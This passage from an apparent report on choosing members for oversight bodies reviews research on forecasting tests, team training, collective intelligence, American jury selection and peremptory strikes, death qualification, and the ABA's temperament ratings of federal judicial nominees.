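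These tests are also better at separating weak forecasters from average ones than good forecasters from the best. The newsletter post reports the same of the proficiency test. A third of known superforecasters scored below its 75th percentile, so a cutoff there would have excluded them. The tests are therefore better suited to screening out weak candidates than to selecting strong ones, but screening out the weak raises a body's average quality much less.

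Selectors might prefer to judge candidates by their written reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model score more than 55,000 written explanations of forecasts for sixty patterns, including confirmation bias and extreme confidence. The combined score correlated 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. Human readers rated some of the same explanations, and their ratings correlated only 0.07 with the accuracy of the individual forecasts. The ratings correlated 0.62 with a measure of the explanations' length, but length had almost no relation to accuracy. The readers did better, with a correlation of 0.40, when the researchers averaged their ratings over ten or more explanations by the same person. In a later dataset, they slightly beat the model on single forecasts. Still, a panel that judges candidates by one memo is likely to reward length.

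### Training and teamwork

Selection is only one way to get better forecasts. The Good Judgment Project also randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work in teams or alone, in experiments that Mellers and her group first reported in 2014. Because the assignment was random, any difference in accuracy is due to the training or teamwork, not to the kind of person who seeks it out.

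The training module took one hour, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for errors such as wishful thinking. Each team had about 15 members, who met on a website to share articles and criticize one another's reasoning. The project advised them on how to do this constructively.

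If half the forecasters worked in teams, the correlation of 0.30 for teamwork means that team members were about 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than those working alone. The same conversion gives about 0.35 for training. By the arithmetic used earlier for hiring, picking the top tenth of candidates on actively open-minded thinking would gain 0.18, and picking the top tenth on intelligence would gain 0.39. Putting ordinary volunteers into a good team improved accuracy more than either kind of selection would, without turning away nine people in ten.

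The reason teams help is less certain. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of a 2021 paper by Satopää, Tetlock and others, attributes most of the gain to less noise, meaning random scatter in people's judgments. Training reduced noise a little, and teamwork reduced it a lot. Team members also spent longer on each question, perhaps because they did not want to let their teammates down.

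These teams differed from committees in that each member entered a separate forecast and never had to agree with anyone. The teams held no votes and had no chairman who might be annoyed by a dissenting forecast.

### Is it the members or the group?

Traits and working conditions contributed almost independently to accuracy in the tournament. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, and training and teamwork together had a correlation of 0.34. All five together had a correlation of 0.45, close to the 0.46 expected if the two sets did not overlap. But the researchers scored individuals, so these results don't settle the separate dispute over whether a group has an ability of its own.

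In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues published *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* in *Science*. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as individuals do on intelligence tests. The researchers called this common factor collective intelligence.

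A group's collective intelligence, meaning its general ability across different tasks, correlated only 0.15 with its members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of its most intelligent member. It correlated 0.26 with members' average score on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored worse (a correlation of −0.41). Groups with more women did better, largely because women scored higher on the eyes test.

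Two critiques followed in 2017. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed the existing data and argued that the support for a general factor was weak. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies with 312 people. They found that members' individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that neither equal turn-taking nor the number of women helped.

In 2021, Christoph Riedl, with Woolley and others, then pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. Their analysis supported the general factor and found that how a group collaborated predicted it better than the members' individual skill. The pooled sample is far larger than the critics' and deserves more weight. However, two of the original authors worked on the analysis, and the disagreement over individual ability is too wide for sample size alone to settle.

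Neither view gives much support to a questionnaire about patience. If Bates and Gupta are right, a body should choose able people. If Woolley and colleagues are right, it should also care how members treat one another, which rules can partly govern. For example, a chair can make sure that everyone speaks before anyone speaks twice. Such a rule might do less than one would expect from the −0.41 correlation, since one person may dominate a discussion because the others have nothing to add.

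### From forecasts to oversight decisions

The tournament gave forecasters nearly ideal conditions for learning, since they answered 121 questions each on average and saw their scores as questions closed. By comparison, OpenAI's safety committee has formally asked for a delay twice.

Rare events make scoring even harder. Suppose each release that a committee reviews carries a 1% chance of a serious incident. One member forecasts 1% every time, and another forecasts 0%. Over 50 releases, there is a 61% chance that no incident happens, in which case the member who said 0% gets a better Brier score even though 1% was the correct estimate. Members' scores on a hundred geopolitical questions can show who forecasts well in general, but not who will be right about the one release in a hundred that goes badly.

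It is also unclear how well forecasting skill transfers to other settings. There is some evidence that it carries over between topics, but Rethink Priorities, a research organization, treats the link between short-term and long-term accuracy as an open question. Himmelstein and colleagues caution that their results may not generalize to fields in which forecasters have more expertise. In a tournament on long-term risks, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on questions that resolved by mid-2025. Both groups beat educated members of the public, but both underestimated the progress of AI. This suggests that forecasting skill would be useful to an AI overseer but wouldn't prevent errors that most people share.

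The evidence includes little about judgment under pressure. The volunteers had no employer with a launch date, and nobody blamed them for a bad forecast. Mellers and colleagues describe what happens to professional intelligence analysts, who often make predictions too vague to score. Critics accused them of missing the signs of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which tempted them to raise more alarms, and then of seeing signs of Iraqi weapons that weren't there, which tempted them to raise fewer. Analysts in this position are adjusting their threshold for raising an alarm in response to the last scandal. A forecasting test taken in private can't show which candidates would resist doing this.

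The most basic difference between forecasting and oversight is that oversight requires value judgments. The Brier score penalizes a false alarm and a missed disaster equally if the forecast errors are the same size, while an oversight body has to decide how many needless delays one averted disaster is worth. Two members can agree that a model has a 5% chance of enabling a serious attack and still vote differently, and no later event will prove either of them wrong. Forecasting tests can help select people who estimate that probability accurately, but what members decide to do about it depends on whether they lean toward caution or approval.

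## Jury selection in American courts

In an American criminal trial, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer can each remove some of the candidates for the jury, and they choose mostly by whether a candidate seems likely to convict or acquit. Nobody has the job of finding the people most likely to reach the right verdict. In theory, each side removes the candidates most hostile to it, which leaves jurors who can decide fairly.

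### How courts question and remove jurors

*Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025) describes Florida's jury selection procedure, which is typical of many states. Officials summon residents at random and send a random group of them to each courtroom. The judge outlines the case and asks everyone some standard questions, and the lawyers then ask particular people follow-up questions. Lawyers call this questioning voir dire.

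Lawyers can have prospective jurors removed in two ways. In a challenge for cause, the lawyer argues that someone cannot be impartial, perhaps because they know the defendant, and the judge decides. Lawyers can make any number of these challenges. A peremptory challenge, or strike, lets a lawyer remove a prospective juror without giving a reason, and each side has only a few. Florida allows each side three for minor offences, six for most felonies and ten for crimes that carry a possible life sentence.

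Kostyshak and Sukhatme's data come from 567 cases in one large Florida county. Judges removed about 31% of the candidates, some because serving would have caused hardship, and lawyers had another 5% removed for cause. Without giving a reason, prosecutors struck 10% and defence lawyers struck 12%, together slightly more than the 20% who sat on a jury.

Lawyers decide which potential jurors to strike with little information. In most of the federal trials that Zeisel and Diamond studied for *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict* (1978), the judge asked about candidates' addresses, jobs, children and earlier jury service. Some judges also asked whether a close friend or relative worked in law enforcement or had been the victim of a crime. Anyone who wanted to get onto the jury, or off it, could shade their answers, much as job applicants do.

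Zeisel and Diamond give the best case for peremptory strikes. Judges should remove extremely prejudiced people for cause. Each side's lawyers can then remove people with less obvious prejudices against that side, leaving jurors with only mild biases. This works if the lawyers can recognize prejudice and both sides are about equally good at it.

The right to remove people without giving a reason also makes discrimination easier to hide. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from striking jurors because of their race, and it later extended the ban to both sides and to strikes based on sex. McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* that this did little because a lawyer accused of a racial strike need only offer a neutral-sounding reason, and courts have accepted almost any. They cite a study of North Carolina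 death penalty trials held after *Batson*, in which prosecutors struck 52.6% of eligible Black candidates and 25.7% of the others.

### What lawyers and their consultants look for

Trial lawyers learn to identify and remove prospective jurors who are likely to dislike their side of the case. In major litigation, they often hire jury consultants, who survey people in the community or stage mock trials to find out what sort of person favours the client, then give the lawyer a profile of good and bad jurors. Some profiles list demographic groups and others list personality traits, which are harder to use because the lawyer has to infer them from the answers to whatever questions the judge allows.

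Juror profiles sometimes fail badly. Zeisel and Diamond mention the Harrisburg trial of Father Berrigan, an antiwar priest, in which a juror who was the mother of four conscientious objectors held out for conviction. Lieberman (2011) reviewed three decades of research in *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection* and concluded that consultants' methods may have some use, but that the studies are too flawed to give a clear answer.

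Lawyers' instincts about which jurors favour their side are partly right. Lehmann and Smith's *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition, Trial Outcomes, and Attorney Preferences* (2013) draws on surveys of jurors, judges and lawyers from felony trials in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and Maricopa County, Arizona. Jurors with higher incomes leaned toward the prosecution. The lawyers seemed to know this, since prosecutors were more satisfied with richer juries and defence lawyers less satisfied. But defence lawyers also strongly preferred juries with more women, even though women leaned slightly toward the prosecution before deliberating.

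The evidence mattered more than the make-up of the jury. Strengthening the prosecution's evidence by one standard deviation reduced acquittals as much as raising every juror's income by about 40%, or replacing four Black jurors out of twelve with non-Black jurors.

### Traits and guilty votes

In *Do They Matter?* (2014), the largest summary of research on juror traits, Devine and Caughlin pooled 464 effects from 272 studies. Judging the defendant guilty correlated 0.17 with jurors' authoritarianism and 0.22 with their trust in the legal system.

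These correlations are about as strong as the one between conscientiousness and job performance, but they concern jurors' tendency to convict rather than their accuracy. When researchers write an ambiguous case for a mock trial, they have no correct verdict to compare the votes with, so they can measure only that tendency.

Attitudes such as authoritarianism do not always predict whether people lean toward a guilty verdict. In *The Jury on Trial*, Cotten, Sivyer and colleagues (2025) gave 556 people online four short case summaries with inconclusive evidence and asked how likely each defendant was to be guilty. Participants also completed scales measuring authoritarianism, preference for social hierarchy, and belief that people generally get what they deserve. Together the three scales explained 2.2% of the differences in guilt ratings, and authoritarianism did not predict them.

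The researchers also varied the drawings that came with the summaries, showing defendants in a secure glass dock to half the participants and beside their lawyers to the other half. Participants who saw the dock gave higher guilt ratings. The correlation was 0.09, as large as for any of the three attitudes, so changing where defendants sit would affect ratings about as much as selecting jurors by one of those attitudes. The sample was young, 79% female and partly made up of students earning course credit, and nobody deliberated, so the study does not overturn 272 earlier ones. But it suggests that the effect of authoritarianism varies with the case. One of the four cases was an assault on a gay man, and authoritarian jurors may have less sympathy for some victims than for others.

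### First ballots

A trait with a weak effect can still matter if the group magnifies that effect. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 criminal trials in Chicago and Brooklyn and reconstructed how each jury had voted on its first ballot. The table gives the outcomes as percentages.

| Guilty votes on first ballot | Convicted | No verdict | Acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
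| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 to 5 | 2 | 7 | 91 |
| 6 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 7 to 11 | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| 12 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

*Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies of deliberating juries, found that the majority on the first ballot gets its way more than 90% of the time, and called this one of the most robust and widely replicated findings in the field. During deliberation, the minority usually comes to agree with the majority, and the reverse seldom happens. The review also listed jurors' authoritarianism among the factors with consistent effects on a jury's decisions.

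To see how much a perfectly informed lawyer could gain from this, suppose that a court follows the federal rule for most felonies, which gives the prosecution six strikes and the defence ten:

1. The two sides can face up to 28 candidates (12 jurors plus 16 strikes). Suppose that half of them would vote guilty on the first ballot.
2. The defence lawyer somehow knows everyone's authoritarianism score and strikes the ten highest. The remaining 18 average about 0.58 standard deviations below the original group.
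3. When votes split evenly, their standard deviation is 0.5. The expected share of guilty votes therefore falls by 0.17 × 0.58 × 0.5, or about 0.05, from 50% to 45%. On a jury of twelve, that is 5.4 guilty votes instead of 6.
4. If jurors make up their minds independently before the first ballot, applying the table to every possible split of twelve votes gives a chance of conviction of about 45% before the strikes and 34% after them.

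Strikes that shift the jury by half a vote can lower the chance of conviction by 11 percentage points, but the effect is much smaller when the evidence is stronger. If 80% of the candidates would vote guilty, the same strikes lower the chance of conviction only from about 86% to 84%.

In a real trial, the prosecutor would also strike jurors, and no lawyer would know the jurors' scores. The calculation still shows why a correlation of 0.17 matters to a lawyer in a close case. The same is true for any body that decides by majority, and an oversight body spends much of its time on close cases because it can approve the easy ones quickly.

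### An experiment with shadow jurors

Trial lawyers say they sometimes win a case while picking the jury. This is hard to check because nobody normally learns how the people they strike would have voted. Zeisel and Shari Diamond addressed this by asking struck jurors to stay for the trial and give their own verdicts.

The experiment covered 12 criminal trials in a federal court in Illinois. The struck jurors sat in the front row of the public seats as a shadow jury. They saw the same exhibits as the real jury, left the courtroom whenever it did, and voted in secret before deliberating. Almost 90% of the people the judges invited took part. The judges announced the strikes without revealing which side had made them, so that the struck jurors would not vote out of resentment.

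Zeisel and Diamond wanted to know what would have happened if there had been no strikes, in which case the first 12 people not removed for cause would have been the jury. One trial, of a couple accused of preparing false tax returns, shows how they worked this out:

1. Seven of the real jurors would have served anyway. The real jury's first ballot was 11 to 1 for conviction, so the researchers assumed that these seven split in the same proportion, giving 6.4 guilty votes.
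2. Struck jurors would have filled the other five seats. Four of them watched the trial and split two to two.
3. The fifth, whom the prosecutor had struck, declined to take part. The prosecutor's other four strikes had split one to three, so the researchers counted the fifth as a quarter of a guilty vote.
4. The total was 8.65 guilty votes out of 12, or 72%. A curve drawn through the first-ballot figures turns this into an 89% chance of conviction.
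5. The real jury's 92% corresponds to a 97% chance, so the strikes had raised the chance of conviction by 8 points.

That was the largest increase in any of the 12 trials. In seven of them the chance moved by 8 points or less in either direction. In the other five it fell by between 13 and 72 points, and all five real juries acquitted:

| Charge | Chance of conviction without strikes | With strikes | Judge's view of the acquittal |
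|---|---|---|---|
| Draft evasion | 41% | 23% | Without merit |
| Buying a stolen television | 42% | 11% | Without merit |
| Mail-order fraud | 55% | 42% | Tenable for a jury |
| Delaying the mail | 17% | 2% | Tenable for a jury |
| Extortion and tax evasion by a politician | 84% | 12% | Without merit |

In three of these trials, acquittal was the more likely result even without strikes. Across all 12 trials, the shifts add up to about 1.3 fewer convictions, and the politician's trial accounts for more than half of that.

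The researchers also scored the lawyers. A score of 0 meant that a lawyer's strikes left the balance of opinion among the candidates unchanged, +100 meant the best possible use of the strikes, and −100 the worst. Prosecutors averaged −0.5, about what they would have scored by striking people at random, and defence lawyers averaged +17. Individual scores ranged from −61 to +62 for prosecutors and from −62 to +48 for defence lawyers. In the politician's trial, the prosecutor mostly removed people who would have voted to convict and scored −61, while the defence lawyer scored +19.

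The lawyers were poor at detecting hostile jurors, which was the purpose of their strikes. Equal skill would not have fixed the imbalance, because the federal rule gave the prosecution six strikes and the defence ten. Zeisel and Diamond calculated the effect of perfect strikes by both sides on a pool of 28 candidates, 14 favouring conviction and 14 favouring acquittal. The prosecutor would remove six who favoured acquittal and the defence would remove ten who favoured conviction, leaving a jury split 8 to 4 for acquittal. The chance of conviction would fall from about 45% to 10%. When interested parties do the screening, the result depends heavily on how many candidates each may remove.

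### Weak points in the experiment

The 12 trials were not a random sample. The researchers chose cases of modest length in which the judge and both sides agreed to take part, and prosecutors in two cases against policemen refused. Judges agreed with only half of the verdicts, compared with 69% in earlier research, which suggests that these cases were unusual.

Many of the votes are estimates. The researchers guessed the votes of nine struck jurors who declined to take part, and assumed that the real jurors who would have served anyway were typical of their jury. In two trials they did not learn the first ballot, and assumed it was 7 to 5 for acquittal because the jury had deliberated for a long time before acquitting.

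A more serious problem is that the struck jurors knew their votes would not send anyone to prison. In most of the trials, Zeisel and Diamond also seated a second shadow jury, drawn at random from candidates whom nobody had questioned individually. Of these jurors, 80% voted guilty, compared with 64% of the real and struck jurors combined. The researchers thought that people may convict more easily when their votes have no consequences.

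The researchers argued that being spectators had not biased the struck jurors, since 66% of them voted guilty, hardly more than the 61% among real jurors. Defence lawyers had made most of the strikes, and had made them more skilfully, so one would expect more guilty votes among the people struck anyway. But this argument relies on the lawyers' skill, which the researchers measured with the same votes. If being spectators had made some struck jurors more willing to convict, defence lawyers would appear to have chosen their strikes well and prosecutors badly, and juries without strikes would appear too severe, all of which the results show. The experiment shows that strikes can change the outcome of a trial, but the size of the effect and its tilt toward acquittal are uncertain.

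The judges' opinions are the closest available measure of the verdicts' accuracy. The five trials with the largest shifts were the five in which the judge disagreed with an acquittal, and the three acquittals that judges thought were without merit had the three largest shifts. The judges did not know how the strikes had altered the juries. This pattern does not establish that strikes made the verdicts worse. The judges would have convicted in 10 of the 12 trials, so almost any shift toward acquittal would have led to disagreement. Two of those three acquittals also involved charges on which juries are often lenient, draft evasion and the purchase of a television worth $50.

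### The jury lottery

Kostyshak and Sukhatme studied the effect of a jury's lean without knowing how anyone would have voted. Chance decides which candidates a defendant gets. A defence lawyer who draws a hostile group will probably use every available strike, while one who draws a friendly group may stop early. The researchers therefore compared the 185 defendants whose lawyers used all their strikes with the 125 whose lawyers stopped one short. If the two groups of cases are otherwise alike, any difference in convictions comes from which candidates the defendants happened to get.

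Defendants whose lawyers ran out of peremptory challenges were about 12 percentage points more likely to be convicted. The gap was 18 to 20 points among Black defendants and 4 to 7 points among other defendants, though the smaller gap could be due to chance. The difference between these gaps could also be due to chance, so the study does not establish that the effect is larger for Black defendants.

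Lawyers with weak cases might strike more people, so the researchers read the police affidavits in each case and coded the evidence, such as confessions, forensic traces and recovered items. The evidence looked much the same in the two groups, and controlling for it, the charges, the judge and the lawyers' experience barely changed the estimate. The effect also did not appear at a false boundary, as lawyers who stopped one strike short did no worse than those who stopped two short, despite having struck more people. Comparing cases handled by the same lawyer gave similar estimates, but they were often not statistically significant because the 305 cases were spread over 138 defence lawyers.

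The result also implies that defence lawyers have some ability to identify hostile candidates, because otherwise using up their strikes would not predict the outcome. This fits their modest positive score in the 1978 experiment. Prosecutors using up their strikes did not predict the outcome, which fits their score of about zero.

Kostyshak and Sukhatme say they cannot tell whether strikes lead to more accurate verdicts, since nobody knows which defendants committed the crimes. They suggest giving both sides more strikes so that luck matters less. Similar defendants would then be more likely to get the same verdict, which would be fairer, but that verdict could still be wrong.

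### Death qualification

In most trials the lawyers decide which leanings to remove, but in death penalty cases the law specifies one, opposition to capital punishment. The same jury normally decides whether the defendant is guilty and, if so, whether to impose death. Before the trial, the court asks candidates about capital punishment and removes for cause anyone whose opposition to it would substantially impair their performance as a juror, a process called death qualification. *Towards Death Disqualification* (Nahoum, 2026) describes the two groups this process excludes, those who would refuse to convict whatever the evidence and those who would never consider a death sentence whatever the crime.

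Death qualification screens out prospective jurors whose opposition to the death penalty would keep them from applying the law, such as those who would acquit a murderer to prevent an execution. That purpose is reasonable, but opponents of the death penalty also tend to differ from supporters in other ways, so the screening changes the makeup of juries in ways it was not meant to.

According to the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group, the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence in *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968) because the state had removed nearly half the prospective jurors for having qualms about capital punishment. The Court said that people who could set their opposition aside must be allowed to serve. But it found the evidence that the remaining jurors were more likely to convict "too tentative and fragmentary".

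By the time of *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), there was more evidence that death-qualified juries convict more readily. Ardia McCree, whom such a jury had convicted in Arkansas, presented several studies showing this and won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3. It assumed for the sake of argument that the studies were right, but held that the Constitution allowed death qualification.

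The Court gave two main reasons. First, it held that the constitutional requirement to draw juries from a fair cross-section of the community protects distinctive groups such as Black people and women, not "groups defined solely in terms of shared attitudes". Second, it held that a jury is impartial if each member will conscientiously apply the law, whatever the balance of opinion among them. It reasoned that chance could have produced the same twelve jurors without making the jury biased.

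The second argument is weaker than it looks, because death qualification pushes every capital jury in the same direction, whereas chance could produce a severe jury for one defendant and a lenient one for the next.

In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall said that the studies all reached the same conclusion and that nobody had rebutted them. He added that the questioning itself does harm, because jurors who have just discussed the punishment tend to assume the defendant is guilty. Mona Lynch and Craig Haney reviewed forty years of research in 2018 and also concluded that death-qualified jurors are more likely to convict. These jurors are also more likely to be white and male, and they are less supportive of defendants' legal protections.

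The screen's effect depends on how many people it removes and how differently they would vote. Suppose it removes 15% of candidates, who would vote guilty 20 percentage points less often than the rest. If half of the full group would vote guilty, 53% of those who remain would. Based on the first-ballot figures, the chance of conviction would rise from about 45% to 52%. As with strikes, the effect would be much smaller when the evidence is strong.

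Recent studies have found that death qualification disproportionately removes Black women. The Death Penalty Information Center cites research by Barbara O'Brien and Catherine Grosso on 11 capital jury selections in Wake County, North Carolina, between 2008 and 2019. Death qualification removed 12% of white candidates, 27% of Black candidates, and 36% of Black women. Including their later strikes, prosecutors removed half of the Black women and 22% of everyone else. Jacinta Gau found a similar pattern in 12 trials in Duval County, Florida, where death qualification removed over 40% of Black women and 16% of white men.

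The Court said in 1986 that there was very little danger of states using the practice to skew juries arbitrarily. These figures make that hard to believe, but they have not changed the law. On 5 December 2025, the Florida Supreme Court rejected an appeal by David Sparre, a death row prisoner who relied on Gau's study. It held that he had raised the point too late, and added that he would have lost anyway because only the group of candidates had to be a fair cross-section, not the jury itself.

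The excluded group has probably grown. In 2025, 52% of Americans supported the death penalty, the lowest level in five decades. Not everyone who opposes it would fail the test, but the same question can exclude more people as public opinion changes, even if no one decides to make the screening stricter.

### Arizona without strikes

Britain abolished peremptory challenges in 1988 and Canada in 2019. Arizona became the first American state to do so, for trials in which jury selection began after 1 January 2022. Lawyers there can now remove candidates only for cause, by showing that they probably cannot be fair. This brings Arizona's juries closer to a random draw. Some legislators and prosecutors wanted peremptory challenges back, and a bill to restore them in criminal trials passed a committee by 6 votes to 4 (*Arizona Eliminates Peremptory Challenges*, Arizona State Law Journal, 2022). *The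 Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race* (Halper and Kashner, 2024) still describes Arizona as the only state without them.

The early results are encouraging. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Jury Selection Changes in Arizona Lead to More Representative Juries*, researchers found a 6% increase in people of colour on criminal juries and a 15% increase in Hispanic jurors. Hung juries and mistrials did not become more common, and the conviction rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019. However, the pandemic fell between those two years and may have changed which cases went to trial. McMurdie and colleagues also conclude that the problems critics predicted have not appeared, but McMurdie, a judge, was one of the two people who petitioned for the change, so he is not a neutral assessor.

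Halper and Kashner make a better comparison. They collected criminal records from Maricopa County, which contains over 60% of Arizona's population, and from New Mexico, which kept its strikes. They used surnames to infer which defendants were Hispanic. After Arizona's ban, the gap in conviction rates between Hispanic and other defendants in jury trials fell by about 13 percentage points relative to New Mexico. The gap did not change in trials that a judge decided alone, as one would expect if juries were responsible.

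The fall was largest in the courtrooms of judges whose juries had convicted Hispanic defendants at the highest rates. This is weaker support than it seems, because unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. Halper and Kashner could not observe the jurors, so they do not know what changed about them. They also have to assume that Hispanic defendants who went to trial after the ban had cases about as strong as before, relative to other defendants' cases.

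Their result and the Florida one measure different things, although one appears to support abolishing strikes and the other appears to support having more of them. Strikes could reduce the effect of luck on individual defendants and still, on average, leave Hispanic defendants facing worse juries. A court would have to decide which of these effects matters more.

Neither study shows whether juries without strikes are right more often. The best hint comes from an experiment, cited by McMurdie and colleagues, that compared racially mixed mock juries with all-white ones. The mixed juries deliberated longer, discussed more information and made fewer errors when researchers checked their statements against the facts of the case. Since having different kinds of people on the jury helped, lawyers who use their strikes to make jurors more alike may be making the jury worse at its job, even when the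 two sides' strikes cancel out.

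## Temperament ratings of American judges

Trial lawyers choose jurors who seem likely to favor their side, but judges have usually passed some check on character. Federal judges serve for life. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms or rejects them, and a committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' association, rates them on professional competence, integrity and "judicial temperament". The ABA asks people who have worked with the nominee about these qualities, while some other countries give future judges formal psychological tests.

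### How the ABA makes a rating

The committee has fifteen members, all lawyers, who come from every federal judicial region. The American Bar Association's *Standing Committee on the Federal Judiciary* (2009) sets out the traditional procedure:

1. The nominee fills in a long questionnaire and signs a waiver that lets the committee see any disciplinary records.
2. One member, the evaluator, reads the nominee's legal writing and interviews judges, colleagues and opposing lawyers.
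3. The evaluator interviews the nominee and passes on any criticisms, so that the nominee can answer them. The committee ignores a criticism if passing it on would expose the person who made it.
4. If the evaluator intends to recommend "not qualified", a second evaluator repeats the review independently.
5. The members read the reports and vote separately for "well qualified", "qualified" or "not qualified".

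Under temperament, the committee looks for patience, courtesy, compassion, open-mindedness, decisiveness, freedom from bias and a commitment to equal justice.

The procedure avoids some weaknesses of questionnaires, because nominees cannot control what lawyers who lost to them in court remember, and cannot fill the list of interviewees with friends. Bay (2025), writing as the ABA's president, put the number of interviews at forty or more. But the committee publishes one overall rating and no separate score for temperament, so researchers cannot easily tell what the temperament screening contributes.

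The committee also rates very few nominees "not qualified". Ballotpedia's *ABA ratings during the Trump administration* counts 10 such ratings among 264 nominees in Donald Trump's first term, and Bay says that the committee gave five of them for professional competence, citing a lack of trial or litigation experience. Between 1989 and February 2026, 22 nominees received the rating, and the Senate confirmed 15 of them. These counts leave out some screening, because several presidents let the committee review candidates before nominating them and could quietly drop the weak ones.

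### Less access since 2025

On 29 May 2025 the Attorney General, Pamela Bondi, ended most of this cooperation. She called the ABA's ratings biased and said that nominees would no longer sign waivers, answer the ABA's questionnaires or sit for its interviews. Bay replied that no one else carried out such a thorough independent review.

The committee still rates nominees, but with less information. In August 2025 it unanimously rated Joshua Dunlap, an appeals court nominee, "well qualified", while telling senators that it had only "limited information" (the American Bar Association's *Nomination of Joshua D. Dunlap to the United States Court of Appeals* (2025)). According to Nomination Notes' *The ABA's more limited access to judicial nominees begs a question*, the committee still aims for forty interviews, but some of the people it approaches have been told not to talk, and some nominees have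 received no rating.

By February 2026 the committee had rated 21 of 30 second-term nominees "well qualified", or 70%, compared with 71% in the first term. The sample is small, and the unrated nominees may have been the doubtful ones. Still, the committee gave its top rating about as often without the nominee's interview and records, which suggests either that it had relied mostly on interviews with colleagues or that the rating never distinguished much between nominees.

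In April 2026, the American Bar Association rated Katie Lane "not qualified" because of her inexperience, its first such rating of Trump's second term. The Senate confirmed her 52 to 46, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump Judge Pick Rated Unqualified by ABA* (2026).

In December 2026 the American Bar Association's committee unanimously rated James Sullivan, a justice of the Texas Supreme Court, "not qualified" for a federal trial court over his temperament. *ABA rates James Sullivan as Not Qualified* (McNeil, 2026) quotes the committee's letter, in which it praised Sullivan's intellect but alleged a physical altercation with a subordinate, excessive drinking in professional settings and intemperate treatment of colleagues and lawyers. Both evaluators invited Sullivan to respond, but he did not.

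Six days later the office of Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, called the allegations "false and disingenuous". It said the altercation was a wrestling match with a court official outside a restaurant, and both men told Senate staff that it was friendly. *Judiciary Committee Democrats dispute Grassley's characterization of findings on judicial nominee* (2026) reports that the ABA has not confirmed that this was the incident, and that Democratic staff, who took part in the same interviews, disagreed with Grassley's account of them.

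Confidentiality makes witnesses willing to criticize a powerful judge, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what they said. The nominee's interview used to provide some protection against false or exaggerated stories. Without it, the committee must either rely on allegations the nominee hasn't answered or ignore them.

### Maroney's critique and her theory

Former senator Joseph Biden once said that he and his colleagues worried most about temperament when they evaluated nominees. The law professor Terry Maroney argues in *(What We Talk About When We Talk About) Judicial Temperament* (2020) that hardly anyone can say what temperament is. Maroney found that most definitions are lists of good qualities, and that nobody explains why the qualities on a list belong together. The ABA's list overlaps only partly with other lists, which include wit, humility and not having a criminal record.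 The alternative is to treat temperament as a mysterious quality that a judge either has or lacks.

The ABA defines temperament loosely enough for a nominee's political commitments to affect the rating. It says that it ignores ideology, but its list of temperament traits includes "freedom from bias". When it rated Leonard Steven Grasz "not qualified" for an appeals court during Trump's first term, it reported colleagues' doubts that he could set aside his "deeply-held social agenda", along with complaints that he had been rude. In its letter on another nominee, Lawrence VanDyke, it repeated interviewees' descriptions of him as arrogant, lazy and "an ideologue". The Senate confirmed both men. The criticisms may have been fair warnings about how the two would judge, but they mixed manners with political commitment, which gave senators who shared the nominees' views an easy reason to dismiss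 the whole letter.

Maroney proposes a definition from psychology, in which temperament means stable habits of feeling and of controlling feelings. Four traits matter most for a judge: positive emotionality (a tendency toward satisfaction, interest and hope), negative emotionality (a tendency toward anger or fear), kindness, and self-regulation. The definition excludes intelligence, legal training, ideology, and a commitment to equality, though the ABA counts the last as temperament. It includes courage, which few lists of judicial temperament mention.

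*Judicial Temperament, Explained* (2021), a shorter account of the theory, illustrates it with two judges who each face a lawyer pressing an argument the judge has forbidden. One barks at the lawyer, feels embarrassed and mumbles that the lawyer should move on. The other calls the lawyer aside and speaks quietly but firmly. Court staff recognize each response as typical of that judge. According to the theory, the first judge reacts more strongly and regulates the reaction less well.

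The theory makes three claims that could guide selection:

- Temperament affects behavior most when stress is high and outside constraints are weak. Judges often work in those conditions, since discipline is rare and appeals courts seldom overturn a ruling because the judge was angry.
- No single profile suits every post. Selectors should ask whether a person fits a particular court, while requiring some kindness, moderate self-control and no extreme tendency to anger.
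- Judges can improve somewhat but will not change fundamentally, so selectors should not expect a hot-tempered lawyer to become a calm judge.

Maroney offered the theory for others to test, and the 2021 account still presents its claims about judges as predictions. The claim about conduct would be fairly easy to test by checking whether judges who scored high on anger before their appointment later draw more complaints, especially in busy courts. The link to sound decisions would be much harder to test because, although the theory predicts that anger shortens deliberation and makes judges more punitive, a harsher sentence is not necessarily a wrong one.

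Better conduct would be valuable even if it didn't improve accuracy. Vidmar (2011), in *The Psychology of Trial Judging*, notes that hundreds of studies have found that people care a great deal about fair treatment, sometimes more than about the outcome. Collier, Stefaniak and Melkote, a federal judge and two law clerks, similarly argue that people can accept even a controversial ruling if they see the process as fair. Courts need losing parties to obey their rulings, so a rude judge may still do damage even if the judge is usually right.

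### Whether the ratings predict good judging

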